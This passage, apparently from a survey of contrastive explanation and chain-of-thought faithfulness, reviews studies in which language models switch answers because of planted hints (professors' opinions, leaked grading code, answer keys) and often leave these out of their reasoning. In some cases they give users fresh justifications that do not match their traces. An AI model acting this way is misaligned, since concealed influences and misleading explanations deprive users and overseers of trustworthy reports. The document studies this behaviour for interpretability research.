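Paranjape and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL used the contrast by swapping the options in the explainer's sentences, giving, for example, "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". A model that relies on the contrast should then tend to choose peanuts. With the largest explainer, accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.3 to 57.6 per cent on Winogrande and from 73.4 to 69.5 per cent on PIQA. If every swap had reversed the model's choice, its Winogrande accuracy would have fallen to about 40 per cent. But not every swap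 gave the model a good reason to change its answer. When people imagined that a swapped sentence was true, they thought it made the other answer more likely in 67 per cent of the Winogrande cases and 59 per cent of the PIQA cases. Some answers may also have changed from wrong to right, which the overall accuracy would not show.

Like a reasoning trace, the explainer's sentences come before the answer. Neither option is the fact or the foil until the second model chooses. The swapping test measures whether the choice depends on the text, which is part of faithfulness. It doesn't test for completeness, because a model could use both the contrast between salty and sweet and something the explainer never mentioned.

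### What separates one label from another

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for the contrast inside the network. They studied classifiers, including one that reads a short biography and assigns it one of 27 professions. The network turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and has another list of the same length, w, for each profession. To score a profession, it multiplies w and h number by number and adds up the results, which gives the dot product w · h.

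To compare a fact with a foil, one subtracts their lists, giving u = w(fact) − w(foil). The fact beats the foil exactly when u · h is greater than zero. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which of the two wins. Jacovi and colleagues therefore discard it and keep only the part of h that lies along u:

C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

They then remove a feature from the input or from h and measure how the fact's share of the probability changes, counting only the fact and the foil:

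δ = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) before removal − the same share after removal

In the invented example, removing the line about the professor gives a difference of 0.50 when the foil is C and 0.13 when it is A, so the hint matters about four times as much when the foil is C.

Jacovi and colleagues found much larger differences in the biographies. When the classifier's answer was "paralegal", hiding names and pronouns lowered its share against "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but its share against "composer" by only 0.02 points. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys are men. An auditor who asked why the classifier chose "paralegal" rather than "composer" could conclude that names and pronouns had almost no effect, even though they strongly affected the choice between "paralegal" and "attorney".

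The results were similar for a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such classifiers tend to label a sentence as following from another if it reuses the other sentence's words. This overlap had an effect of 0.433 when the foil was "neither" and 0.006 when it was "contradicts".

Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that removing a concept such as gender from h tests only whether the final layer uses the concept, so it can miss the concept's influence in earlier layers.

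They also compared these explanations with ones made without a foil. In a few examples where the classifier was wrong, the word picked out without a foil usually matched the word picked out for one of the foils. They suggest that an explanation with no stated foil may still have an implicit one. The reader may have a different foil in mind, and she could not tell from the explanation that the two differ.

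### One next word rather than another

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it has far more possible foils than a classifier. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing methods to ask why a model predicted one next token instead of another. The simplest uses a gradient, which measures how quickly an output changes as an input changes slightly:

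g*(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [q(yₜ | x) − q(y_f | x)]

Here x is the input, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents its i-th token, yₜ is the token the model predicted, y_f is the foil, and q is the model's score for a token. The formula measures an input token's influence on the gap between the two tokens' scores, while the ordinary gradient, which lacks the second q, measures influence on the predicted token's score alone. The sum of the absolute values in g*(xᵢ) measures the size of a token's influence. Yin and Neubig also took the dot product of g*(xᵢ) and xᵢ, which shows whether the token supports the prediction or the foil. Their third method erases each input token in turn and measures how the gap changes.

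One of their examples is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The ordinary methods often attribute the prediction mostly to the token just before it, here "from". That word helps explain the "-ing" ending, but not why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". With "crying" as the foil, the contrastive explanation highlights "dog", since dogs typically bark. With "walking" as the foil, it highlights "stop", which suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

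Yin and Neubig then tested whether these explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning each saw 400 sentences, each with two possible next words, and had to say which word GPT-2 had preferred. The model was right in half of the cases, so participants couldn't do well just by picking the correct word.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Explanations judged useful |
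|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input, no foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Stating the foil improved accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points with either method, though Yin and Neubig report that both differences are statistically significant. For erasure, the share of explanations that participants called useful rose much more, by 18 points. The study also favoured contrastive explanations, because participants were already choosing between the two words that the explanation compared. Someone reading a model's output in ordinary use may have a different alternative in mind.

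A contrastive question may be precise enough when its foil is a kind of word rather than an exact word, as in "Why did the model choose a masculine pronoun rather than a feminine one?" Yin and Neubig computed explanations for 10,000 foils per predicted word and grouped the foils whose explanations were alike. "She", "her" and "herself" fell into one group when the prediction was "he".

These methods explain one token at a time, which makes them hard to apply to an answer that follows a long trace. When the model in the invented example writes "B", its trace is already part of the input. If the trace ends by concluding that B is right, the gradient for B rather than C will probably point to that conclusion, even if the model reached it because of the professor's opinion. To find the professor's influence, one would have to ask a similar question about the earlier tokens of the trace and choose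 a foil for each.

### What the asker might have in mind

Jacovi and colleagues, like Yin and Neubig, could state their foils because they asked the questions themselves. Other people usually just ask "why?", which can be as ambiguous as the question about Adam and the apple.

Psychologists and philosophers have sorted contrasts into types. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and that psychologists with rival theories of explanation had been studying questions with different contrasts. According to Miller's *Contrastive Explanation*, Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish a plain question about a fact from three kinds of contrast: between properties of one object, between two objects, and between two times. The table combines the two lists and applies them to the invented example.

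| What the fact is compared with | Described by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Van Bouwel and Weber | Why did the model answer B? |
| The event not happening | Hilton | Why did it answer B rather than not answer B? |
| Another property or choice | Both | Why did it answer B rather than C? |
| Another object | Van Bouwel and Weber | Why did this model answer B when another model answered C? |
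| Another time | Van Bouwel and Weber | Why did it answer B today when it answered C last week? |
| The normal case | Hilton | Why did it answer B rather than what it normally answers? |
| A moral or legal ideal | Hilton | Why did it answer B rather than what it should have answered? |
| The aim of a plan | Hilton | Why did it fail to answer correctly? |

The normal case is a norm about what usually happens, and the ideal is a norm about what ought to happen. Hilton illustrates the normal case with a train crash, an example from Hart and Honoré. The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains regularly travel that fast and that heavily loaded without crashing, people call the bent rail the cause, because it distinguishes this journey from a normal one.

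The choice of norm can determine whether the invented trace leaves out anything important. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model should decide on the subject matter alone. A model that ignored the professor would usually answer C, so the hint accounts for the difference between the actual answer and her ideal. But if another reader knows that this model nearly always agrees with professors and considers that normal, he may want to know only why the professor favoured B.

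### Experiments on guessing the foil

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people work out which foil an asker means. They wrote 15 short vignettes, with three versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, the room is hot, Frank would like cooler air, and Sally opens the window. Someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The possible foils in the vignettes included a different action, a different person doing it, and the action not happening.

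Besch and Gerstenberg recruited 200 people in the United States and divided them into four groups. Every group read all 15 vignettes and chose one of three options for each, but each group had a different task:

- **Foil selection:** say what the asker meant, that is, which alternative the asker was comparing the event with.
- **Prior expectation:** say what could happen next, before learning what did happen.
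- **Closeness:** say which alternative is closest to what happened.
- **Hindsight expectation:** say what could have happened instead, after learning what did happen.

Each vignette had three options, which gave 45 percentages per group. Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentages from the first group with those from each of the others. Foil selection correlated with prior expectation at 0.58, with closeness at 0.62 and with hindsight expectation at 0.82. Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in foil selection, and adding the other two measures raised this only to 72 per cent.

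The three measures were also strongly correlated (0.86 between prior and hindsight expectation), so the study can't separate them cleanly. The percentages aren't independent either, because the three options in a vignette must add up to 100. Besch and Gerstenberg therefore ran a second analysis on the individual choices. Compared with treating all three options as equally likely, hindsight expectation predicted the choices much better, closeness somewhat better, and prior expectation worse.

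The window scenario illustrates why hindsight matters. Before Sally acts, readers may expect Frank to do something, since he is the one who wants cooler air. In one version, turning on the air conditioning would work and opening the window would not. Once readers learn that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour. The natural alternative to her opening the window is then that she turned on the air conditioning. So people seem to use the event as evidence about what the asker found surprising.

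Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, collecting 50 answers from each model for each vignette and task. They counted how often a model's most common foil was also the most common human choice. They also computed cross-entropy, which is lower when the distribution of a model's answers better predicts the distribution of people's answers.

| Model | Matches with the most common human foil, out of 15 | Average cross-entropy |
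|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2.63 |

Random guessing would produce about 5 matches on average, so the two smaller models did little or no better than chance. The two larger models often agreed with the most common human choice, but their cross-entropy, where lower is better, was poor. Using one half of the human participants to predict the other half gave a cross-entropy of 0.86. Assigning each of the three options a probability of one third would give the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, which is better than any of the four models' scores. The models probably scored poorly because they gave nearly the same answer every time, even for vignettes on which people disagreed.

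The models' foil choices were also only loosely related to their own expectations. For GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B, hindsight expectation was the best predictor of the three, as it was for people. But when Besch and Gerstenberg repeated the analysis of individual choices, none of the three measures predicted any model's foils better than treating the options as equally likely.

These results have several limits. The models could output only a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do if they reasoned first, which Besch and Gerstenberg suggest testing. The newest of the four models, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025. Participants and models chose from ready-made foils in only five scenarios, all about a person's action, and they read the questions without hearing which word was stressed. There was also no real asker whose intention could settle which foil was correct, so a match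 shows only agreement with most people. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who put why-questions to chatbots may need to state the foil. Winikoff similarly advises letting users choose one.

### The trace comes before the question

Foils raise different problems for explanations given on request and for reasoning traces. When a user asks a model why it answered B, the model must guess the foil unless she states it, and it can guess wrongly, as Willie Sutton did with the priest. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that explainers may prefer foils for which they have a coherent explanation. If so, a model that can explain the subject matter well may interpret the question as being about that, even if the user suspects that something else in the prompt swayed the answer.

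A model usually writes its trace before anyone has asked why it gave its answer, so there is no foil yet. Often there is no fact yet either, because the model hasn't given its answer, although its internal states may already determine it. The reader supplies the foil afterwards. If she resembles the people in the experiment, she chooses it partly in response to the answer, by thinking about what could have happened instead. The trace can contain what she needs, but the model could not have selected its contents to suit her question.

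A user can avoid this problem by setting the foil in advance, for example by asking the model to explain, as it reasons, why it rejects each of the other options. The trace would then have stated foils, like the templates that Paranjape and colleagues used. But the request is part of the prompt, so it may change the reasoning or the answer. It also covers only contrasts between options. If the reader wants to compare this run with one in which the prompt did not mention the professor, the model can only predict what it would have answered.

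If the user asks afterwards instead, she can name her foil exactly, but she gets a new text that may misdescribe the earlier computation.

The trace may also affect which foil the reader chooses. Suppose that in the invented example the trace contains a long argument against A and only one line dismissing C. The reader may then see A as the more serious alternative and wonder why the model answered B rather than A. The hint makes a difference of only 0.13 to that contrast, so a trace that omits it will look nearly complete. The hint makes a difference of 0.50 to the contrast between B and C, so omitting it matters much more there. Researchers could test this conjecture by giving people the same answer with different traces and asking which alternative they had in mind.

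## Hint tests as why-questions with a fixed foil, 2023 to 2026

Someone who reads a finished trace has to supply a foil, but in a hint test the researchers set the foil in advance. They ask a model the same question with and without a suggested answer in the prompt, so they know what it answers in each case. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its trace mentions the suggestion.

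### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test in four steps:

1. **Baseline run:** put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer and trace.
2. **Hinted run:** put the same question again, with a hint that points to one of the wrong options.
3. **Selection:** keep the case only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
4. **Judgment:** decide, usually with a second language model as the judge, whether the trace from the hinted run acknowledges the hint.

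The result is the fraction of kept cases in which the trace contains an acknowledgment of the hint. Most researchers call this a faithfulness rate. "Disclosure rate" is more exact, because a trace could contain that acknowledgment and be inaccurate about everything else.

The selection step excludes cases where the hint had no visible effect, but it keeps some where the model changed its answer by chance. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example runs each prompt once. The model gives an answer other than B without the hint and then B with it in 0.80 × 0.65 = 52 per cent of pairs. Two runs of the unhinted prompt would show the same change in 0.80 × 0.20 = 16 per cent of pairs. So she should expect about 31 per cent of the switches she attributes to the hint even without it.

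Researchers try to reduce this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable token every time, but some variation remains. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans found that randomness and small changes in wording switched 1 to 5 per cent of answers, so they studied hints with larger effects, typically 10 to 30 per cent in reasoning models.

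Judges also apply different rules. Chua and Evans told their judge to check whether the trace stated or suggested that the model would have chosen another option without the hint. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count. Young's main judge had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A simpler method searches the trace for words such as "professor".

### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

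Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they planted misleading features in prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern. The features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the features in their traces. The study tested models such as GPT-3.5, which came before today's reasoning models.

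Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones, using questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. The table shows how often each reasoning model disclosed a hint that had changed its answer.

| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside an option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
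| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

Reasoning models disclosed most hints more often than ordinary models did, but their disclosure rates varied greatly with the hint. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly increase disclosure.

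Chua and Evans suspected that training on ratings of the whole response teaches models not to disclose hints. To test this, they asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses from the reasoning models, where only one response in each pair disclosed the hint. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that did not disclose it in 63 to 71 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a substitute for rating systems that Chua and Evans could not access.

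Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known figures in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

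Young then tested similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models in nearly 42,000 runs on 498 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the average disclosure rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's size did not predict its rate. The models disclosed hints about their own supposed earlier answers least often (35.5 per cent) and hints from a stolen answer key most often (79.4 per cent).

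The measured disclosure rate depended heavily on the judge. For the professor's opinion, it was 53.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 but 97.3 per cent with a method that first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining traces to three other models. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of them as relying on the opinion. A trace can mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer, just as van Fraassen mentions the milkman's clatter without saying "because".

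### Tracing a hint inside a model

A hint test shows that a hint changed the answers, but not how. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a calculation involving a cosine the model could not easily work out. The user suggested a final answer, and the model wrote steps that led to it.

The model had worked backwards. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it decides on the final number "and then figures out the steps that get there". For example, if the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user suggests 4, the cosine has to be 0.8, so the model can write 0.8 as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. In a similar problem with an easy square root, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

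This is unusually direct evidence that a hint shaped both the answer and the steps, but it comes from one example. The researchers chose prompts where they already suspected backward reasoning, and their method could not show why the model attended to the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a less detailed method on several families of models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict when a model would rationalise a hinted answer. The probes could do this before the model had written any of its trace. So the internal states already contain some information about the hint's effect when the trace begins, even if the trace never mentions it.

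### The question a hint test asks

The design of these tests closely fits van Fraassen's and Lipton's theories, though none of the studies presents its test as an application of them. Researchers use a hint test to ask why the model gave the hinted answer rather than the one it would otherwise have given. In the invented example, the fact is B and the foil is usually C. Chua and Evans's rule for their judge comes close to stating this question, since it requires the trace to suggest that the model would have chosen differently without the hint.

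The odds show why the foil matters. The odds of B over C are the probability of B divided by the probability of C.

| Foil | Odds of B without the hint | Odds of B with the hint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6 | about 9 times |
| A | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 | 0.65 / 0.05 = 13 | 3.25 times |

The hint reverses the model's preference between B and C, but it only strengthens the preference for B over A, which was already four to one without the hint. If a difference-maker is something whose removal would reverse the preference, the trace in the example omits the difference-maker for foil C but not for foil A. Miller's definition requires some change that would produce the foil. It gives the same result when the only possible change is to remove the hint, because removing the hint usually produces C and hardly ever produces A.

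Van Fraassen's favouring test gives a different result, because the hint raises the odds of B against both foils. Lipton's difference condition can support either verdict, depending on what is compared. The model's preference between A and B is the same in the hinted and unhinted runs. But within the hinted prompt, a professor supports B and nobody supports A, which resembles Lewis having an invitation from Monash and none from Oxford.

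The theories therefore differ on whether the trace that doesn't mention the hint completely answers the question of why the model chose B rather than A. Researchers can avoid a yes-or-no verdict by reporting the size of the effect, since a factor that multiplies the odds by nine matters more than one that multiplies them by three. But to call a trace complete or incomplete, they have to choose between the theories or set a threshold.

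The test also fixes what van Fraassen called the relevance relation, by accepting only answers that cite the planted hint. A trace that accurately describes how the model interpreted the question and weighed the evidence still fails if it omits the hint. A disclosure rate of 59 per cent therefore means that 59 per cent of the selected traces cite the hint. It doesn't measure how complete each trace is, or what share of them would be complete for every reader.

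### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Many reasoning models write a trace and then a separate answer for the user, which may include an explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words associated with each hint, using 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
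|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So in more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed a reference to the hint in the trace. The share of these trace-only cases varied widely between models. It was 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used none of the words in its 819 answers, although 93 per cent of its traces contained at least one of them.

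These figures depend on a crude keyword search. Young considers it conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount, because its lists include common words such as "expert", "source" and "pattern", which may appear in a trace for unrelated reasons, especially a long one. The selection rule is also looser than in the standard test, because it doesn't require the model to have answered differently without the hint.

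It is also unclear how many of the trace-only cases mislead anyone. In most cases from the models with the highest rates, the answer was just a letter. On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash concluded in its trace that A was right, noted that the answer key gave C, and chose C. Its full answer was "C", which gives the user no explanation rather than a false one.

In one worse case, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that medical knowledge supported B. It then answered D, as the hint suggested, and told the user that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which makes deposits on a catheter less likely. This argument did not appear in the trace. A user who asked why the model chose D rather than B would have received the wrong explanation. In another, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it would avoid stating that an option was false, "to avoid confusion".

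The type of hint affects where a model discloses it. The words appeared in both the trace and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases with the professor's opinion, but only in the trace in 62.7 per cent of cases with the stolen answer key. *Unspoken Hints*, which tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Flash on mathematics and logic problems, similarly found that the models acknowledged a user's suggestion more openly than a leaked answer. They also tended to mention hints written as equations but use bare answers without mentioning them, perhaps because an equation gives the model something to work through.

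A trace can therefore answer a reviewer's question about the prompt even if the text the user sees does not. So what the reviewer sees (the trace, a summary of it or only the answer) matters as much as what the trace contains.

### A replication on thirty models

Anthropic said in its safety reports on several models released in 2025 that hint tests had become uninformative because those models rarely used the hints. A replication posted online in 2026 tested this claim by applying Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint to thirty models: ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight.

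All thirty models still followed hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the older ones, and followed correct hints more often than wrong ones. The newest GPT models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely disclosed them, though for these and many other recent models the judge could read only a summary of the trace.

Every model was also more likely to disclose a wrong hint than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points across the thirty models. Cornish and Rogers (2025) had found a larger difference when they gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6 per cent of cases and helpful hints in fewer than 2 per cent.

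Part of the gap comes from an uncertain foil. A right hint can change an answer only if the model was wrong without it, so the experimenters used questions that each model had got wrong. But when asked again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got these questions right about 15 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31 per cent. A model that answers correctly with a hint may therefore have solved the problem by itself, in which case there is no influence to disclose. In van Fraassen's terms, the question of why it gave the right answer rather than the wrong answer it *would otherwise have given* may have a false presupposition.

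To control for this, the replication ran each unhinted question five times and dropped any that the model got right at least once, which removed about 41 per cent of the data. The median gap fell from 34 to 19 points but remained for all thirty models. A second check counted any mention of the hint as disclosure, whether or not the trace relied on it, and gave a median gap of about 21 points. Each check removes a different source of error, so the 19-point gap from the first may still depend partly on how the judge decided what counts as relying on a hint.

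Conflict between a wrong hint and the model's own reasoning may explain the rest. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that the statements in a trace usually help the model reach its answer, and that mentioning a hint often does not. Mentioning it can help when the model needs a reason to change course, as in "Wait, the professor suggested answer B". This is less necessary when the hint is right, because the model can often find good reasons for the answer. The replication did not test this explanation.

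In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and disclosed them much more often. Young also found a much higher disclosure rate for the model, 74.8 per cent compared with their 39 per cent. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference.

The replication suggests that the judge is part of the reason. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.8, but when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same traces, the disclosure rate came close to 39 per cent. Nobody had labelled the traces by hand, so the replication can't show which judge was right. It also had to use its own instructions for the judge, because Chen and colleagues had not published the exact instructions for theirs.

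In one case where the judges disagreed, the question was what to do about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. The prompt included grading code that accepted only B, seeking a legal guardian for her. DeepSeek-R1's trace repeatedly concluded that C was right because a competent patient may refuse treatment. It mentioned several times that the code accepted B, but ended in favour of C. The model then answered B and gave the user new arguments for appointing a guardian.

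Claude 3 Opus judged that the trace did not disclose the hint's influence, because the trace contained an argument against using the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it did, because the model's reasoning favoured C, so the switch to B must have come from the code. The second judgment in effect explains why the model answered B rather than C. This is reasonable, but it has to be inferred from the trace and the answer together, because the trace never states that the model chose B because of the code. Whether the trace is complete depends on whether a reader can be expected to make that inference.

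The replication has other weaknesses. For most models, the results for right hints come from only 14 to 63 MMLU questions and 11 to 83 GPQA questions. People designed the experiments, but an automated research system did most of the work on them, and the write-up's author was about 85 per cent confident in its basic conclusions. The gap appeared in every model, so its existence seems fairly secure, but its size seems uncertain.

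### When a hint leads to good reasons

Suppose a student hears that her professor favours B, looks at the problem again and finds a good argument for B that she had missed. She might reasonably give the argument without mentioning the professor. If a hint affects a language model in the same way, it is less obvious that the trace has to mention the hint.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined how hints affect traces that do not mention them. They used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found 40 questions on which a professor's opinion made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one trace in which the model had given the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then carried out three steps:

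1. Cut the trace off after a given sentence.
2. Put the remaining sentences into a prompt that contained the question but not the hint.
3. Let the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it gave the hinted answer.

They repeated this for every sentence in the trace. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. The written reasoning could therefore lead the model to the hinted answer even after the hint had been removed. Macar and colleagues describe the hint as nudging many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often in the hinted traces.

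So the reasons in a silent trace may have helped produce the answer. This makes it harder to claim that such a trace omits the difference-maker for B rather than C. If the model recalls a fact in favour of B only in the hinted run, then recalling that fact is also a difference between the runs and a cause of B. It satisfies Lipton's condition just as the hint does, though it comes later in the causal chain.

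Which of the two an explanation should cite depends, as before, on whether the asker wants to know what in the prompt influenced the answer or which considerations about the subject matter did. The foil does not determine this. A hint test measures only the prompt's influence, which is one reason Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful whenever it omits the hint.

The quality of the reasons matters too. If the argument for B is sound and a reader can check it, she doesn't need to know about the professor to decide whether B is correct. But in Macar and colleagues' experiment the hinted answers were all wrong, so the reasons for them were flawed or one-sided, and such flaws can be hard to spot. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports informal tests in which other models read such traces. Even leading models that could easily answer the question themselves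 often agreed with the faulty reasoning.

A reader who can't reliably check the reasons therefore benefits from knowing about the hint, even if she cares only about the subject matter. If she knows that a professor's opinion steered the model towards B, she can look for evidence for C that the trace omitted. Similarly, the student who found a good argument can leave out the professor when someone asks for the best case for B, but not when someone asks why she looked for it or how hard she looked for arguments on the other side.

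## The dispute over incomplete and unfaithful traces, 2025 to 2026

The student who argues for B without mentioning her professor has left something out, but everything she says may be true. If a reasoning trace does the same, Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete and possibly still faithful. The two sides disagree partly about words, but also about what a reader can safely conclude from such a trace.

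### Four conditions on a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues published the first version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability*, in July 2025 and have since revised it. They argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer, so anyone who uses it as an explanation should also test it. To find out how many researchers rely on traces in this way, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7 per cent, the methods or safety arguments would fail if the traces misrepresented the model. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40 per cent. These counts depend on how one selects and classifies the papers. For autonomous systems, the share fell from 63 per cent in the first version to 38 per cent in the revision.

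Barez and colleagues set four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the answer. If one can replace a statement with its negation and still get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the written reasoning and not from some other factor that the reasoning conceals.
- **Completeness:** the trace "discloses all critical causal aspects for the justified conclusion".
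- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows the standards of its subject, such as logic or law.

They illustrate dependence with the triangle whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the line. The trace still includes the steps about Pythagoras' theorem, but they are not why the model answered 32.

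A trace can meet the completeness condition while leaving out much of the real process, because Barez and colleagues want it to work as an idealised causal model. They cite the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argued that such a model can be enough for people to understand an AI system. They add that people can rely on a complete trace to understand or predict what the language model does. This builds a purpose into their definition, but they don't say how someone with a different purpose should decide which causes are critical.

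The soundness condition fits badly with the others. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an accurate report of bad reasoning is faithful, which seems right for a reader who wants to find the mistake.

Relevance is also hard to test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. They conclude that the step had little effect. But they also report that when researchers block one route to an answer inside a network, another can take over. The model might have used the written step and fallen back on memory only when the step was missing. Miller's definition of an actual cause allows for this, because one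 can change the suspected cause while holding other variables at their actual values. Doing that inside a language model requires access to its internal states.

### What a reader can still conclude

Barez and colleagues treat some unfaithful traces as worse than others. They distinguish three kinds of failure by the conditions each one violates and what the trace can still be used for.

| Failure | Example | Conditions broken | What the trace is still good for |
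|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | A hint determines the answer, and the trace argues for it on other grounds | Dependence, relevance, completeness | It is actively misleading, because it describes a process that did not produce the answer |
| Silent error correction | The trace gives a hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment | Relevance, completeness, soundness | It is partly useful, because the answer is right but the written route may be wrong |
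| Latent shortcut | The model uses a memorised pattern that the trace doesn't mention | Completeness | It is useful once someone has validated it |

They describe a trace with a latent shortcut as "lossy, not false". This is close to Zaman and Srivastava's view that a trace can omit a cause without misdescribing the others. The two sides could therefore agree about such a trace and disagree only about whether to call it unfaithful.

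They would still disagree about a trace in a hint test that doesn't mention the hint. Barez and colleagues put this trace in the first row, which is right if the points in the trace did nothing to produce the answer. If those points helped lead the model to B, as the experiments by Macar and colleagues suggest, the trace is closer to the third row. The right row depends on the individual trace, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint isn't enough to identify it.

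In a brief reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it remains a dangerous risk. That risk may justify caution, but it doesn't show that a trace omitting a hint is false.

### Other tests of the same traces

Zaman and Srivastava first posted their reply in December 2025 and published it at ACL, a conference on language processing, in July 2026. In the conference abstract, they clarify that they claim only that missing hint words do not prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

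Zaman and Srivastava tested three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares beside the suggested option. For every hint, at least 80 per cent of the traces in which the model switched to the suggested answer did not disclose the hint. They then applied two other tests to the traces that did not disclose the hint.

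In the filler test, the model answered again with the hint still in the prompt but the whole trace replaced by three dots. If the answer changed, the original trace was counted as faithful because it had contributed to the answer. Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer for 58 of 95 silent traces on one set of questions with black squares. The larger Llama-3.3-70B, tested with the metadata hint on another set, changed its answer for only 1 of 471 silent traces, so it hardly needed the trace to follow the hint.

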